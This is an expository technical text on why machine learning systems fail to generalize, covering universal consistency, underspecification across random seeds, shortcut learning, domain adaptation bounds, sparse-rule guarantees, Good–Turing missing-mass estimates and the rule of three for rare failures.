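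Blanchard also proves exactly which processes these are. However one divides the possible inputs into countably many regions, the number of regions visited must grow more slowly than the number of cases. If one case in every hundred keeps falling into a new region, no learner can drive its average error to zero for every function.

The condition still allows errors to continue forever. For example, if the number of regions visited grows like the square root of the number of cases, and the learner errs on each first visit, it makes 1,000 errors in the first million cases and 10,000 in the first hundred million. Its average error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the total number of errors grows without limit, and every error occurs in an unfamiliar situation. Hanneke also shows that no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process allows learning, so a user cannot check in advance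 that the condition holds.

The results become much weaker when the loss from a single error has no upper limit. Learning is then possible for every function only if the process visits a finite number of different inputs, and *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) proves that plain memorization is as good as any other rule in this setting. At this level of generality, the learner has no guarantee on inputs it has not seen before.

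Universal consistency also does not guarantee how quickly a learner improves. The textbook no-free-lunch theorem shows that, for each sample size, there is a problem on which the learner still does badly. Luc Devroye proved a stronger result in 1982. For any learning rule and any sequence of error rates that starts low enough and falls to zero, however slowly, there is a single problem on which the rule's expected error rate stays at or above the sequence at every sample size, even though a perfect classifier exists. Guaranteeing faster learning requires a further assumption about the problem.

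### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In 2024, Xu and colleagues used a diagonal argument to conclude that hallucination is inevitable for language models. In outline, they list all the models, M₁, M₂ and so on, and all the prompts, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the right answer to each prompt sᵢ as some text that none of the first i models gives. Model M₃₀ is therefore wrong on s₃₀ and every later prompt, and every other model is likewise wrong on infinitely many prompts. More training does not help, because the retrained model is also on the list.

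As with Putnam's sequence, the right answers in this argument depend on what the models output. The argument does not show that a model must be wrong about questions people actually ask, such as what the capital of France is, because the answers to those questions do not depend on the model's output.

The theorem also does not determine how often errors occur. Suppose users send prompt s₁ half of the time, s₂ a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. The errors that the construction forces on M₃₀ then occur in about one request in 540 million. This is how Suzuki and colleagues can accept the theorem and still call such errors statistically negligible. But if users started sending only prompts from s₃₀ onward, M₃₀ would be wrong every time.

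## Many rules that fit the same training data

In the best-known version of Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle, from 1955, an object is grue if it is green and observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before t. "Bleen" is the same with the colors swapped.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out for mentioning a time, because whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green object as one that is grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker "green" is the word that mentions a time. The choice of programming language causes the same difficulty for Solomonoff induction. Goodman thought people trust "green" because it has a long record of use in successful predictions. That explanation rests on human habits, so it gives us no reason to expect a neural network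 to share the preference.

Goodman's puzzle is about which conclusions data can justify. It leaves open whether real training procedures ever return grue-like rules. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for evidence that this happens.

### Underspecification and structural conflict

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification as a property of a pipeline, the whole procedure that turns training data into a trained model. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different rules that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This causes trouble when the rules behave differently on data from other distributions. The pipeline selects rules by their performance on data like the training data, so it may return a bad rule even when a good one was available.

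They contrast this with structural conflict, in which the rule that scores best on data like the training data is not the one the designers want. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged suspicious. The doctors may have known things that the photos do not show, so a rule that ignored the ink would score worse on held-out photos from the same source. Any network trained well on such data would also rely on the ink.

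The colored pixel is a case of underspecification, because x scores exactly as well as x XOR y on red-cornered photos. It would become a conflict if dog photos always had a red corner, cat photos always had a yellow one, and 4% of photos were too dark to show the animal. Training would then reward the wrong rule, because a network that reads the corner would label every photo correctly, while one that looks at the animal would have to guess on the dark photos and get about 2% of all photos wrong.

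Retraining the same system several times can help show whether a failure comes from a structural conflict or an underspecified pipeline. A structural conflict should make all the copies fail in the same way. If the pipeline is underspecified, copies that differ only in some arbitrary choice should agree on ordinary test data but diverge under other conditions.

Either cause can produce shortcut learning, a term Robert Geirhos and colleagues used in 2020 for cases where a system learns a rule that works on data like its training data but is not the intended solution. The rule usually depends on a spurious feature, a property that predicts the answer in training but not in all conditions of use.

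### An epidemic forecast

The simplest example that D'Amour and colleagues give is a standard epidemic model with two unknown numbers. Of N people, S are still susceptible and I are infected. The transmission rate is β, and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Infections change at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D.

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and

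dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

Cases therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and we can estimate only this difference from early case counts. The rate is 0.1 a day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 (0.2 − 0.1) and when β = 1.1 and D = 1 (1.1 − 1). In a city of a million people that starts with 10 infections, both versions give about 200 infections after 30 days.

They then part ways. Let R = βD, the number of people whom one case infects while everyone is susceptible. Susceptible people disappear at the rate β(I/N)S, and dividing the equation for I by this one and integrating gives the infected share of the population as

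1 − s + (ln s)/R,

where s is the share still susceptible. Infections peak when s has fallen to 1/R, so the peak share is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

For R = 2 this is about 15%, and for R = 1.1 it is about 0.4%. The city would have to prepare for either 153,000 simultaneous infections or 4,300.

D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from this model and fitted β and D to the early infections by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and adjusts it step by step to reduce the error. The initial guess for D determined which pair of values they got. Different pairs fitted the observed data identically but gave forecasts whose peaks were orders of magnitude apart. A wrong choice of model can't explain the failure, because the data came from the same model they fitted.

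More early case counts would fix the growth rate more precisely but hardly help to separate β from D. A clinical measurement of how long patients stay infectious would provide D, and β could then be calculated from the growth rate. For example, if D = 10 and the growth rate is 0.1, then β = 0.2. Epidemiologists who advise governments use such outside data.

### Genetic scores

The same ambiguity occurs in real data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up small contributions from many genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that analysts can hardly tell from the data which of them matters, so they group correlated variants into clusters and keep one from each.

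D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, whose participants are mainly British, to build 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure. Each score used a different choice of genetic variants to represent groups of correlated variants. The scores did about equally well on new British participants, but their performance varied much more on participants classed as "non-British". The correlation between the scores' rankings on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relationship. Choosing the score that did best on British data would therefore help little in finding one that works for other people. A standard method of choosing the representative variants did slightly better than random choice on the British participants and no better on the non-British ones.

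### Image classifiers that differ only in their random seed

A random seed is a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as a network's initial weights and the order of its examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They tested both sets on corrupted photos and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Tests like these, which probe a particular behavior outside ordinary test data, are called stress tests. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies.

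| Test photos | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.11 | 86.2 ± 0.09 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies vary about 20 times as much on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones. Their individual answers differ more than the averages suggest. Two copies disagree on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photos and on 51% of ObjectNet photos. BiT is much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its copies vary more on photos with altered contrast and on ObjectNet.

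Seeds still account for little of the brittleness in this experiment. Pixelation lowers the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points, and a favorable seed recovers only a few of those points. D'Amour and colleagues reply that changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally good rules. They conjecture that varying the optimizer, the learning rate and other routine choices would reveal many more.

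On ordinary test data, the variation between seeds is largely noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) developed a way to remove that noise. Among 60,000 fully trained networks for a small-image task, the best and worst scores differed by 1.4 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was only 0.033 points. Networks in the top quarter on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

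The differences were real under distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of a smaller ResNet on ImageNet and estimated a true standard deviation in accuracy of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photos and 0.257 on a test set of sketches. He could not explain why the variation grows under shift.

### Medical systems

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with systems meant for clinical use. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease, using retinal photos from four types of camera. Accuracy varied more between copies on a fifth type of camera than on the ordinary test set. Two of the copies had stated confidence that matched their results about equally well on the familiar cameras, but much better for one copy than the other on the new camera. A hospital could therefore choose between two systems that appeared identical and install the one whose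 confidence is a less reliable guide to its errors.

The results for skin conditions are weaker. Ten copies of a classifier varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. In a permutation test, chance could easily explain most of this extra variation, except possibly in one skin type (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory.

Another system predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network designs, on data from a set of about 700,000 patients. To test whether the versions relied on hospital routine instead of physiology, they shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and became more variable. These changes also altered the decisions of two versions that differed only in their seed,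 but for mostly different patients.

### Language models and shortcuts

The largest differences between seeds appear on a test of grammar. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

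Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs like this one ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best run had learned only a little about the difference between subject and object.

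*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among these 100 models, the relatively successful ones and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. This may be why a model that has settled on the shortcut does not drift to the better rule.

D'Amour and colleagues found that the pretraining seed matters too. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On a task of matching pronouns to people, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The correlation between a model's treatment of professions and the proportion of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. It was almost unrelated to accuracy, so the models did not need strong gender stereotypes to do the task well.

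### Whether the effect persists in newer models

Tests of newer language models suggest that changing the random seed used in training has little effect on average accuracy but changes many individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Benchmark accuracy hardly depended on the seed, except in two runs where training had become unstable. But agreement between models on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuned versions of one model that are both 60% accurate but make the same prediction in only 20% of cases.

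Larger models seem to vary somewhat less between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-word probabilities differ between seeds. Late in training, larger models trained from different seeds became more alike again, while smaller ones never did. Models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones, which suggests that the seed matters most where there is little data.

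*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) includes a test of an extra training stage at 3 billion parameters. The benefit had the same direction in all three seeds for every category of downstream task. For word-for-word retrieval, a narrower ability, the effect was positive in two seeds and negative in the third.

These experiments suggest that underspecification persists in language models' individual answers. They are weaker evidence about brittleness, because they mostly used standard benchmarks and did not test for the kind of large differences under distribution shift that McCoy and colleagues found. They also used models far smaller than the leading commercial systems, which are too expensive to pretrain dozens of times.

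### How much data it takes to choose between two processes

When two rules differ slightly on the training distribution, enough data should eventually separate them. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculate a minimum for this. Suppose that either of two known processes could have produced the data and that all n examples come from one limited window of inputs. Within the window, the processes differ by a root-mean-square amount of at most ε, and each measurement contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For any method of choosing between them, the probability of choosing correctly, in the worse of the two cases, is at most

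Φ(√n ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This covers cross-validation, because it too uses only data from the window.

Since Φ(1.645) is 0.95, a method that is to be right at least 95% of the time needs

n ≥ (2 × 1.645 × σ/ε)² ≈ 10.8 (σ/ε)².

One of the paper's examples compares sin x with the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880.

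Between −π and π, the curves are nearly identical, with a root-mean-square difference ε of about 0.0015. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 800. If the inputs are spread evenly between −π and π and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes at least 51,000 measurements to tell the two apart with 95% reliability. If ε is zero, as it is for x and x XOR y on red-cornered photos, reliability can't exceed 50%, however many measurements there are.

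The formula gives the minimum number of examples needed, and a particular method may need more. It is also uninformative when the noise is very small, because the limit then approaches 100%. Aguilar and colleagues found that cross-validation can still fail in that situation. They generated data from a sine curve and used cross-validation to choose among sine and cosine features, two kinds of polynomial and the raw input. This selected the correct features in 81.3% of 300 trials and a polynomial in the rest. Scoring the candidates on points just beyond the training window gave the right choice every time, but this requires data from outside the window.

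### Ways of choosing a better rule

The usual answer to Goodman is to prefer simple rules, and experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that neural networks already do this to some extent. This helps when the intended rule is the simpler one. In McCoy and colleagues' test, though, "same words, so implied" is simpler than any rule that distinguishes subject from object. A stronger preference for simplicity might lead all 100 runs to learn the shortcut, so they would no longer vary but would still be brittle. McCoy and colleagues suggest that models may need stronger inductive biases, and in this case the bias would have to favor grammatical structure. A more specific proposal is a preference for sparse rules, which use few features of the input.

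Another option is to train several copies and average their predictions. D'Amour and colleagues point out that some of the equally good rules do badly in new conditions, so an average over all of them may not beat one carefully chosen rule. Ensembles are more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the copies can disagree on them. For example, disagreement rose from 16% on ImageNet to 51% on ObjectNet. This detection fails when all copies make the same mistake. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, all 100 runs gave the wrong answer to 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test examples, although some of those 526 had doubtful labels.

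Engineers can also add stress tests and keep only the models that pass. This addresses underspecification by adding a criterion for choosing among rules that otherwise score the same. However, D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated, so a model that passes a test with misspelled words may still fail one on grammar. If ten requirements were independent and half the models met each one, only about one in a thousand would meet all ten. Stress tests also cover only the changes that someone anticipated.

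When a problem is underspecified, a better bias need not make a system less accurate on ordinary data, because the constraint selects a different rule from many that score about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues found preliminary support for this in the kidney system, which performed as well on ordinary test data when they removed the time of day from its inputs. In a structural conflict, the constraint would reduce accuracy. For example, a skin classifier that ignored the ink would do worse on photos that contain it.

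Aguilar and colleagues report a larger benefit in a network that detects tumors in stained tissue. They trained it on slides from three hospitals and tested it on slides from another hospital with different staining. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without correction for staining, the network scored about 0.998 on the training hospitals and 0.754 on the new one, with a standard deviation of 0.059 across seeds. Converting all slides to a common stain raised the score on the new hospital to 0.984 and cut the standard deviation to 0.001.

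The correction worked because someone knew that staining varies between hospitals and has nothing to do with whether tissue is cancerous. Applying a fixed, randomly chosen color change instead lowered the score to 0.631. Partial knowledge can also do harm. In an artificial task with four interacting periodic inputs, a network given the correct transformation for only some of them made larger errors outside the training window than a network given none.

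## What can be guaranteed when conditions change

Domain adaptation studies learners that are trained on one distribution and used on another, like the tumor detector tested on slides from a new hospital. Its theorems state what a user must know about the change to guarantee a low error rate. In most of them, the learner has labeled examples from the training distribution and, at best, unlabeled inputs from deployment. For example, a hospital may have scans from its new machine but no confirmed diagnoses for them yet.

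### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known guarantee. For every rule h in a hypothesis class H,

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + D + λ.

The training error here is the true error rate under the training distribution. D measures how well the class H can distinguish the training distribution from the deployment distribution. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in training and how often they disagree in deployment. λ is the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule in H achieves.

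To prove the bound, let g be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever h errs in deployment, either g errs too or the two rules disagree, so the deployment error of h is at most that of g plus the rate at which they disagree in deployment. This rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in training by at most D. Whenever they disagree in training, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement in training is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

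Suppose that 10% of the photos in deployment have a yellow corner, and that H contains only x and x XOR y. The two rules never disagree in training and disagree on 10% of photos in deployment, so D is 0.1. The rule x is always right, so λ is zero. Both rules have zero training error, so the bound for each is 10%. That is the actual error of x XOR y, but it is too high for x, which makes no errors. If every deployment photo had a yellow corner, the bound would rise to 100%. Aaronson and colleagues criticize bounds of this type because a change in one irrelevant pixel can make them useless.

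An engineer can estimate D without any labels from deployment by training a classifier to guess which distribution each input came from. The classifier can use only rules that mark where two members of H disagree. If the best such classifier errs on 40% of the training inputs and 40% of the deployment inputs, D is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Estimating D from samples adds a term to the bound. This term grows with the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier that uses 1,600 word counts, bringing the term down to 0.1 takes roughly 100 million unlabeled inputs from each distribution.

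λ is harder to pin down, because estimating it requires labels from deployment. Anyone with enough of those could train on them directly. In practice the user has to assume that λ is small.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews. They trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of products such as books or DVDs, then tested them on clothing reviews. They could reasonably treat λ as negligible, because people praise different products in much the same words. The easier it was to tell a product's reviews from clothing reviews, the worse that product's classifier did on clothing. But the bound's numerical value was useless, because for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin flip.

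The theory also covers learners that get some labeled examples from deployment. For a class of this size and a distance similar to those in the reviews, the bound is lowest when a learner with at least about 3,130 labeled clothing reviews ignores the other products' reviews, even if the supply of those is infinite.

### What unlabeled data cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no algorithm is guaranteed to make up for a large D or a large λ by studying the deployment inputs before choosing a rule. By the bound, a small D and a small λ are together enough for a guarantee. Covariate shift, the assumption that each input has the same right answer in training and deployment, can't replace either of them. If it holds and only one of D and λ is small, then for every algorithm and every sample size there is a problem on which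 the algorithm has at least an even chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

As an example where D is small, suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 0.999 in steps of 0.001. Training uses only the 500 odd-numbered points (0.001, 0.003 and so on), all labeled 0, and deployment uses only the 500 even-numbered points (0, 0.002 and so on). H contains threshold rules, which answer 1 below some cutoff and 0 from there on. Two such rules disagree only on the points between their cutoffs, where the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one. One point is 1/500 of either set, so D is only 0.002.

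Now imagine one world where every deployment point has the label 0 and another where every deployment point has the label 1. Covariate shift holds in both, because no point occurs in both training and deployment. As with the swapped photo labels, the learner receives the same data in both worlds, so its two error rates add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or higher. In the second world λ is 0.998, because no single cutoff classifies both sets of points well.

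The problem in this example also arises with photographs and sentences, where there are usually far more possible inputs than a sample contains. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that the same input is then unlikely to appear in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with the assumption that right answers do not change.

A second example, in which λ is small but D is large, also undermines a popular remedy. Training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and labelled 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All deployment inputs lie above 0.9. The threshold rule with the lowest training error has its cutoff at 0.7. It errs only on the top tenth of the training inputs, but it gets every deployment input wrong.

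The remedy is re-weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble deployment inputs. Here it moves the cutoff to 1, which reduces the deployment error from 100% to zero if deployment inputs have the label 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they have the label 0. Both cases are consistent with covariate shift if training and deployment points are interleaved above 0.9, as in the first example. In both cases λ is at most about 0.2, and the learner can't distinguish them.

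These theorems extend the logical claim to learners that have seen any number of unlabeled inputs from deployment, but they do not show that real labels alternate between neighboring points.

### When a situation is rarer in training than in use

No learner can succeed on the interleaved points because the deployment inputs never occur in training. If each had even a small chance of occurring there, enough data would eventually expose a wrong rule. The weight ratio ρ measures that chance relative to deployment. It is the smallest ratio of training probability to deployment probability among all sets of situations that make up at least a share ε of deployment. The measure comes from *Domain adaptation*, in which Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner (2012) investigated whether a larger sample from the wrong distribution can replace a sample from the right one.

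Aaronson and colleagues use the weight ratio ρ to extend the standard guarantee. A rule that errs on a share ε of deployment cases must err on at least a share ερ of training cases, so the usual proof still works with ερ in place of ε.

Suppose that scans from a portable machine make up 10% of a clinic's cases but 0.01% of the training data, and that the two distributions are otherwise alike. Then ρ is 0.001. For the earlier class of 2^20 rules, with ε and δ both at 0.01, the sufficient number of examples rises from about 1,850 to about 1.85 million. Much of the extra data is needed just to find portable scans. A 99% chance of including at least one requires 44 of the clinic's own cases, but about 46,000 training cases. If the training distribution has no portable scans, ρ is zero, and no amount of training data gives a guarantee.

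This result is more hopeful than the three-term bound, in which D could stay near 0.1 no matter how many examples the learner had, but it assumes that the class contains a rule that is always right. Ben-David (2012) warns in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that the guarantee can become meaningless when the learner cannot get its training error down to zero. In the clinic, a system with a training error of 0.01% could get every portable scan wrong and so have an error rate of 10% in use.

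The weight ratio is also often zero. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) says that when inputs have many dimensions, the training data typically do not cover the deployment distribution, and re-weighting cannot be applied. Aaronson and colleagues likewise say that their weight-ratio theorem leaves out most cases that matter in practice.

Even a good weight ratio may not be enough. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study problems with covariate shift in which every input is at least half as common in training as in deployment. The learner also knows a very small class, with a VC dimension of 1, that contains a perfect rule for deployment. As Ben-David states the theorem, no algorithm can solve all such problems if its labeled and unlabeled examples together number fewer than

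√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N),

where N is the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, with ε and δ both at 0.1, this is about 870 trillion examples. Most of them can be unlabeled, which makes them cheaper but no less numerous.

A rule that is perfect in deployment may be wrong on training inputs that never occur in deployment, so the learner has to work out which training examples are relevant. This is difficult because a sample from N equally likely inputs rarely contains the same input twice until its size approaches √N, as in the birthday problem. If the known class instead contained a rule that was perfect in training, the learner could learn that rule. With a weight ratio of one half, the learned rule's error rate in deployment would be at most double its error rate in training, and the learner would need no deployment data.

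Ben-David also describes an assumption that removes the dependence on N. Under this assumption, nearby inputs usually have the same label because few inputs fall near the borders between labels. This excludes the world in which interleaved points have opposite labels, and it lets a learner copy the label of the most similar training example. But with d features and m labeled examples, part of the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to m^(−1/(d+1)). Halving that part takes 2,048 times as much data with ten features and 2^101 times as much with 100.

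### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers situations that never occurred in training. It requires the training and deployment distributions to match only on certain features. A rule is k-sparse if its answer depends on at most k of an input's n features. Suppose the true rule is k-sparse and the learner returns a k-sparse rule that fits all its training examples. Given enough examples, the learned rule will very probably have an error rate of at most ε in deployment, provided the features used by either rule have the same joint distribution there as in training. All other features may change in any way.

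Whether the learned rule errs on an input depends only on the features that either of the two rules uses, at most 2k in total. If these features are distributed as before, the error rate is unchanged, so the standard guarantee still limits it.

Searching for the right features requires few additional examples. By the finite-class formula, about 2,900 examples are enough to learn a rule that uses three out of 1,000 yes/no features, with ε and δ at 0.01. With a million features, about 5,000 are enough. If the training and test distributions overlap only partly on the relevant features, the number grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the weight ratio calculated on those features alone. A pixel color that never occurred in training makes the ordinary weight ratio zero, but it doesn't affect ρ if neither the true rule nor the learned one uses that pixel.

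The example of x and x XOR y shows why the features used by both the true rule and the learned rule matter. The true rule, x, uses only the animal, so if cats and dogs are as common in deployment as in training, the distributions agree on everything it uses. But x XOR y also uses the pixel, so a learner that returned it would still fail on images with yellow corners. Restricting the learner to rules with one feature excludes x XOR y and leaves x, just as it excludes "grue", which depends on time as well as color.

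A sparse rule can still be a shortcut that uses a single feature. Suppose half the birds in a photo collection are water birds, half the backgrounds show water, and in training water birds always appear against water and other birds never do. A rule that uses only the background is as sparse as one that uses only the bird, and fits the training data equally well. If the proportions stay the same in deployment but birds and backgrounds are independent, the background rule is right only half the time. The theorem does not cover this change because the joint distribution of bird and background differs, even though the distribution of each feature is the same. A user could list the features a learned rule uses, but checking the condition also requires knowing which features the true rule uses.

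The theorem also takes the division of the world into features as given, so Goodman's objection about the choice of words applies to it. If the inputs were described by y and by z = x XOR y, the intended rule, z XOR y, would use two features, while the unwanted rule, z, would use only one. Aaronson and colleagues propose in response that the world always reaches a learner through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels. This may be true of channels, but a neural network that classifies photos receives pixels, and no small set of pixels determines whether a photo shows a cat. Applying the theorem to photos would first require a method for extracting a few meaningful features, and that method would itself have to keep working under the new conditions.

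To reduce the dependence on a particular description, Aaronson and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the features. It still applies when a rotation has mixed the features, but the number of examples can grow in proportion to n rather than log n. The more flexible definition also makes bad rules harder to exclude. For example, x XOR y depends only on whether x − y is zero, so it needs just one weighted sum, as x does, and a preference for fewer sums no longer favors x. The guarantee remains valid because it now requires the distributions to agree on x − y too.

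Aaronson and colleagues also tested sparsity on 2024 census data. They trained linear classifiers on about 81,000 people in California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested the classifiers on about 59,000 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, many of doubtful relevance to income. A penalty on the classifier's weights controlled how many columns it used. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged so that high and low earners count equally.

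| Columns used (average) | California, held-out data | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 311 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| 604 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

An engineer with only Californian data would see almost no difference between the classifiers with 102 and 702 columns, but in Texas they differ by 9.5 points. The denser classifiers also used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states, as one would expect from the theorem. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association, because they compared the columns one at a time and do not know which features the true rule uses. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the columns it keeps, which may explain part of the effect. When they relaxed the penalty from its second-weakest setting to its weakest, the classifier gained only about one column, but accuracy in Texas fell from 79.0% to 77.3%.

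## The arithmetic of rare situations

A learner can meet unfamiliar situations even when it is trained and deployed on the same distribution, because any finite sample leaves out many rare situations. Together, these situations, called the long tail, can be common. If 100,000 unusual situations are possible on the road and each has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on any given trip, about one trip in ten includes at least one of them.

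### Estimating what a sample has missed

The missing mass is the probability that the next case will be of a kind that never occurred in the training sample. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the sample, and his wartime assistant I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of cases in the sample whose kind occurred exactly once.

Suppose a wildlife camera takes 20 photos: nine of foxes, five of deer, three of badgers, and one each of an otter, a marten and an owl. Three of the 20 photos show a species that appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next photo shows a new species is 15%.

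This works because we can treat each photo as if it were taken after the other 19 and check whether its species is already among them. The species is missing from the other 19 only if it is a singleton, which is the case for three of the 20 photos. On average, the estimate therefore equals the missing mass after 19 photos, which is slightly more than the missing mass after 20.

With only three singletons, the estimate is rough. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that for heavy-tailed distributions, the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass tends to 1 as the sample grows. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) gives a convergence rate that is faster when the tail is heavier, since a heavy tail keeps producing singletons.

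The estimate also depends on what counts as the same kind. If the camera's owner distinguished foxes in snow from foxes in rain, there would be more singletons and a larger missing mass.

### How slowly the missing mass shrinks

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyzes a very simple learner that stores every example with its label. It gives the stored label when an item comes up again and errs on every new item. An item with probability p is absent from n examples with probability (1 − p)^n, so the learner's expected error rate is

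sum of p(1 − p)^n over all items,

which is also the expected missing mass.

If there are m equally likely items, the missing mass after n examples is about e^(−n/m). With 1,000 items, it is 0.7% after 5,000 examples and 0.005% after 10,000, so more data soon solves the problem.

Many real quantities, such as word frequencies, roughly follow a power law instead. Suppose that the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to i^(−a), with a greater than 1. After n examples, the learner has probably seen most items with a probability well above 1/n and few of those with a probability well below it. The probability falls to 1/n at a rank i* that grows in proportion to n^(1/a). The total probability of all items beyond that rank is proportional to i*^(1−a), so

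missing mass ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

At a = 2, the exponent is −1/2, so cutting the missing mass to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. The missing mass is about 0.7% after 10,000 examples and 0.07% after a million. At a = 1.1, the exponent is −1/11, so the same cut takes 10^11 times as much data. The missing mass is still about a third after a million examples and 9% after a trillion.

Hutter calls this a toy model, and it leaves out generalization from one item to another. He notes that measured learning curves for large neural networks often have exponents smaller than 1/2 in magnitude, which the model would produce when a is less than 2. Other mechanisms could produce similar curves, so the match is only weak evidence that real networks are limited by unseen items.

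### What a clean record can show

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This chance falls below 5% when pn reaches 3. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

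Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to autonomous vehicles in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this.

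A fleet with no deaths needs the fewest miles to demonstrate its safety. Kalra and Paddock also assumed a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers and asked how far it would have to drive to measure that rate to within 20%. That precision requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years. Injuries are more frequent, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate.

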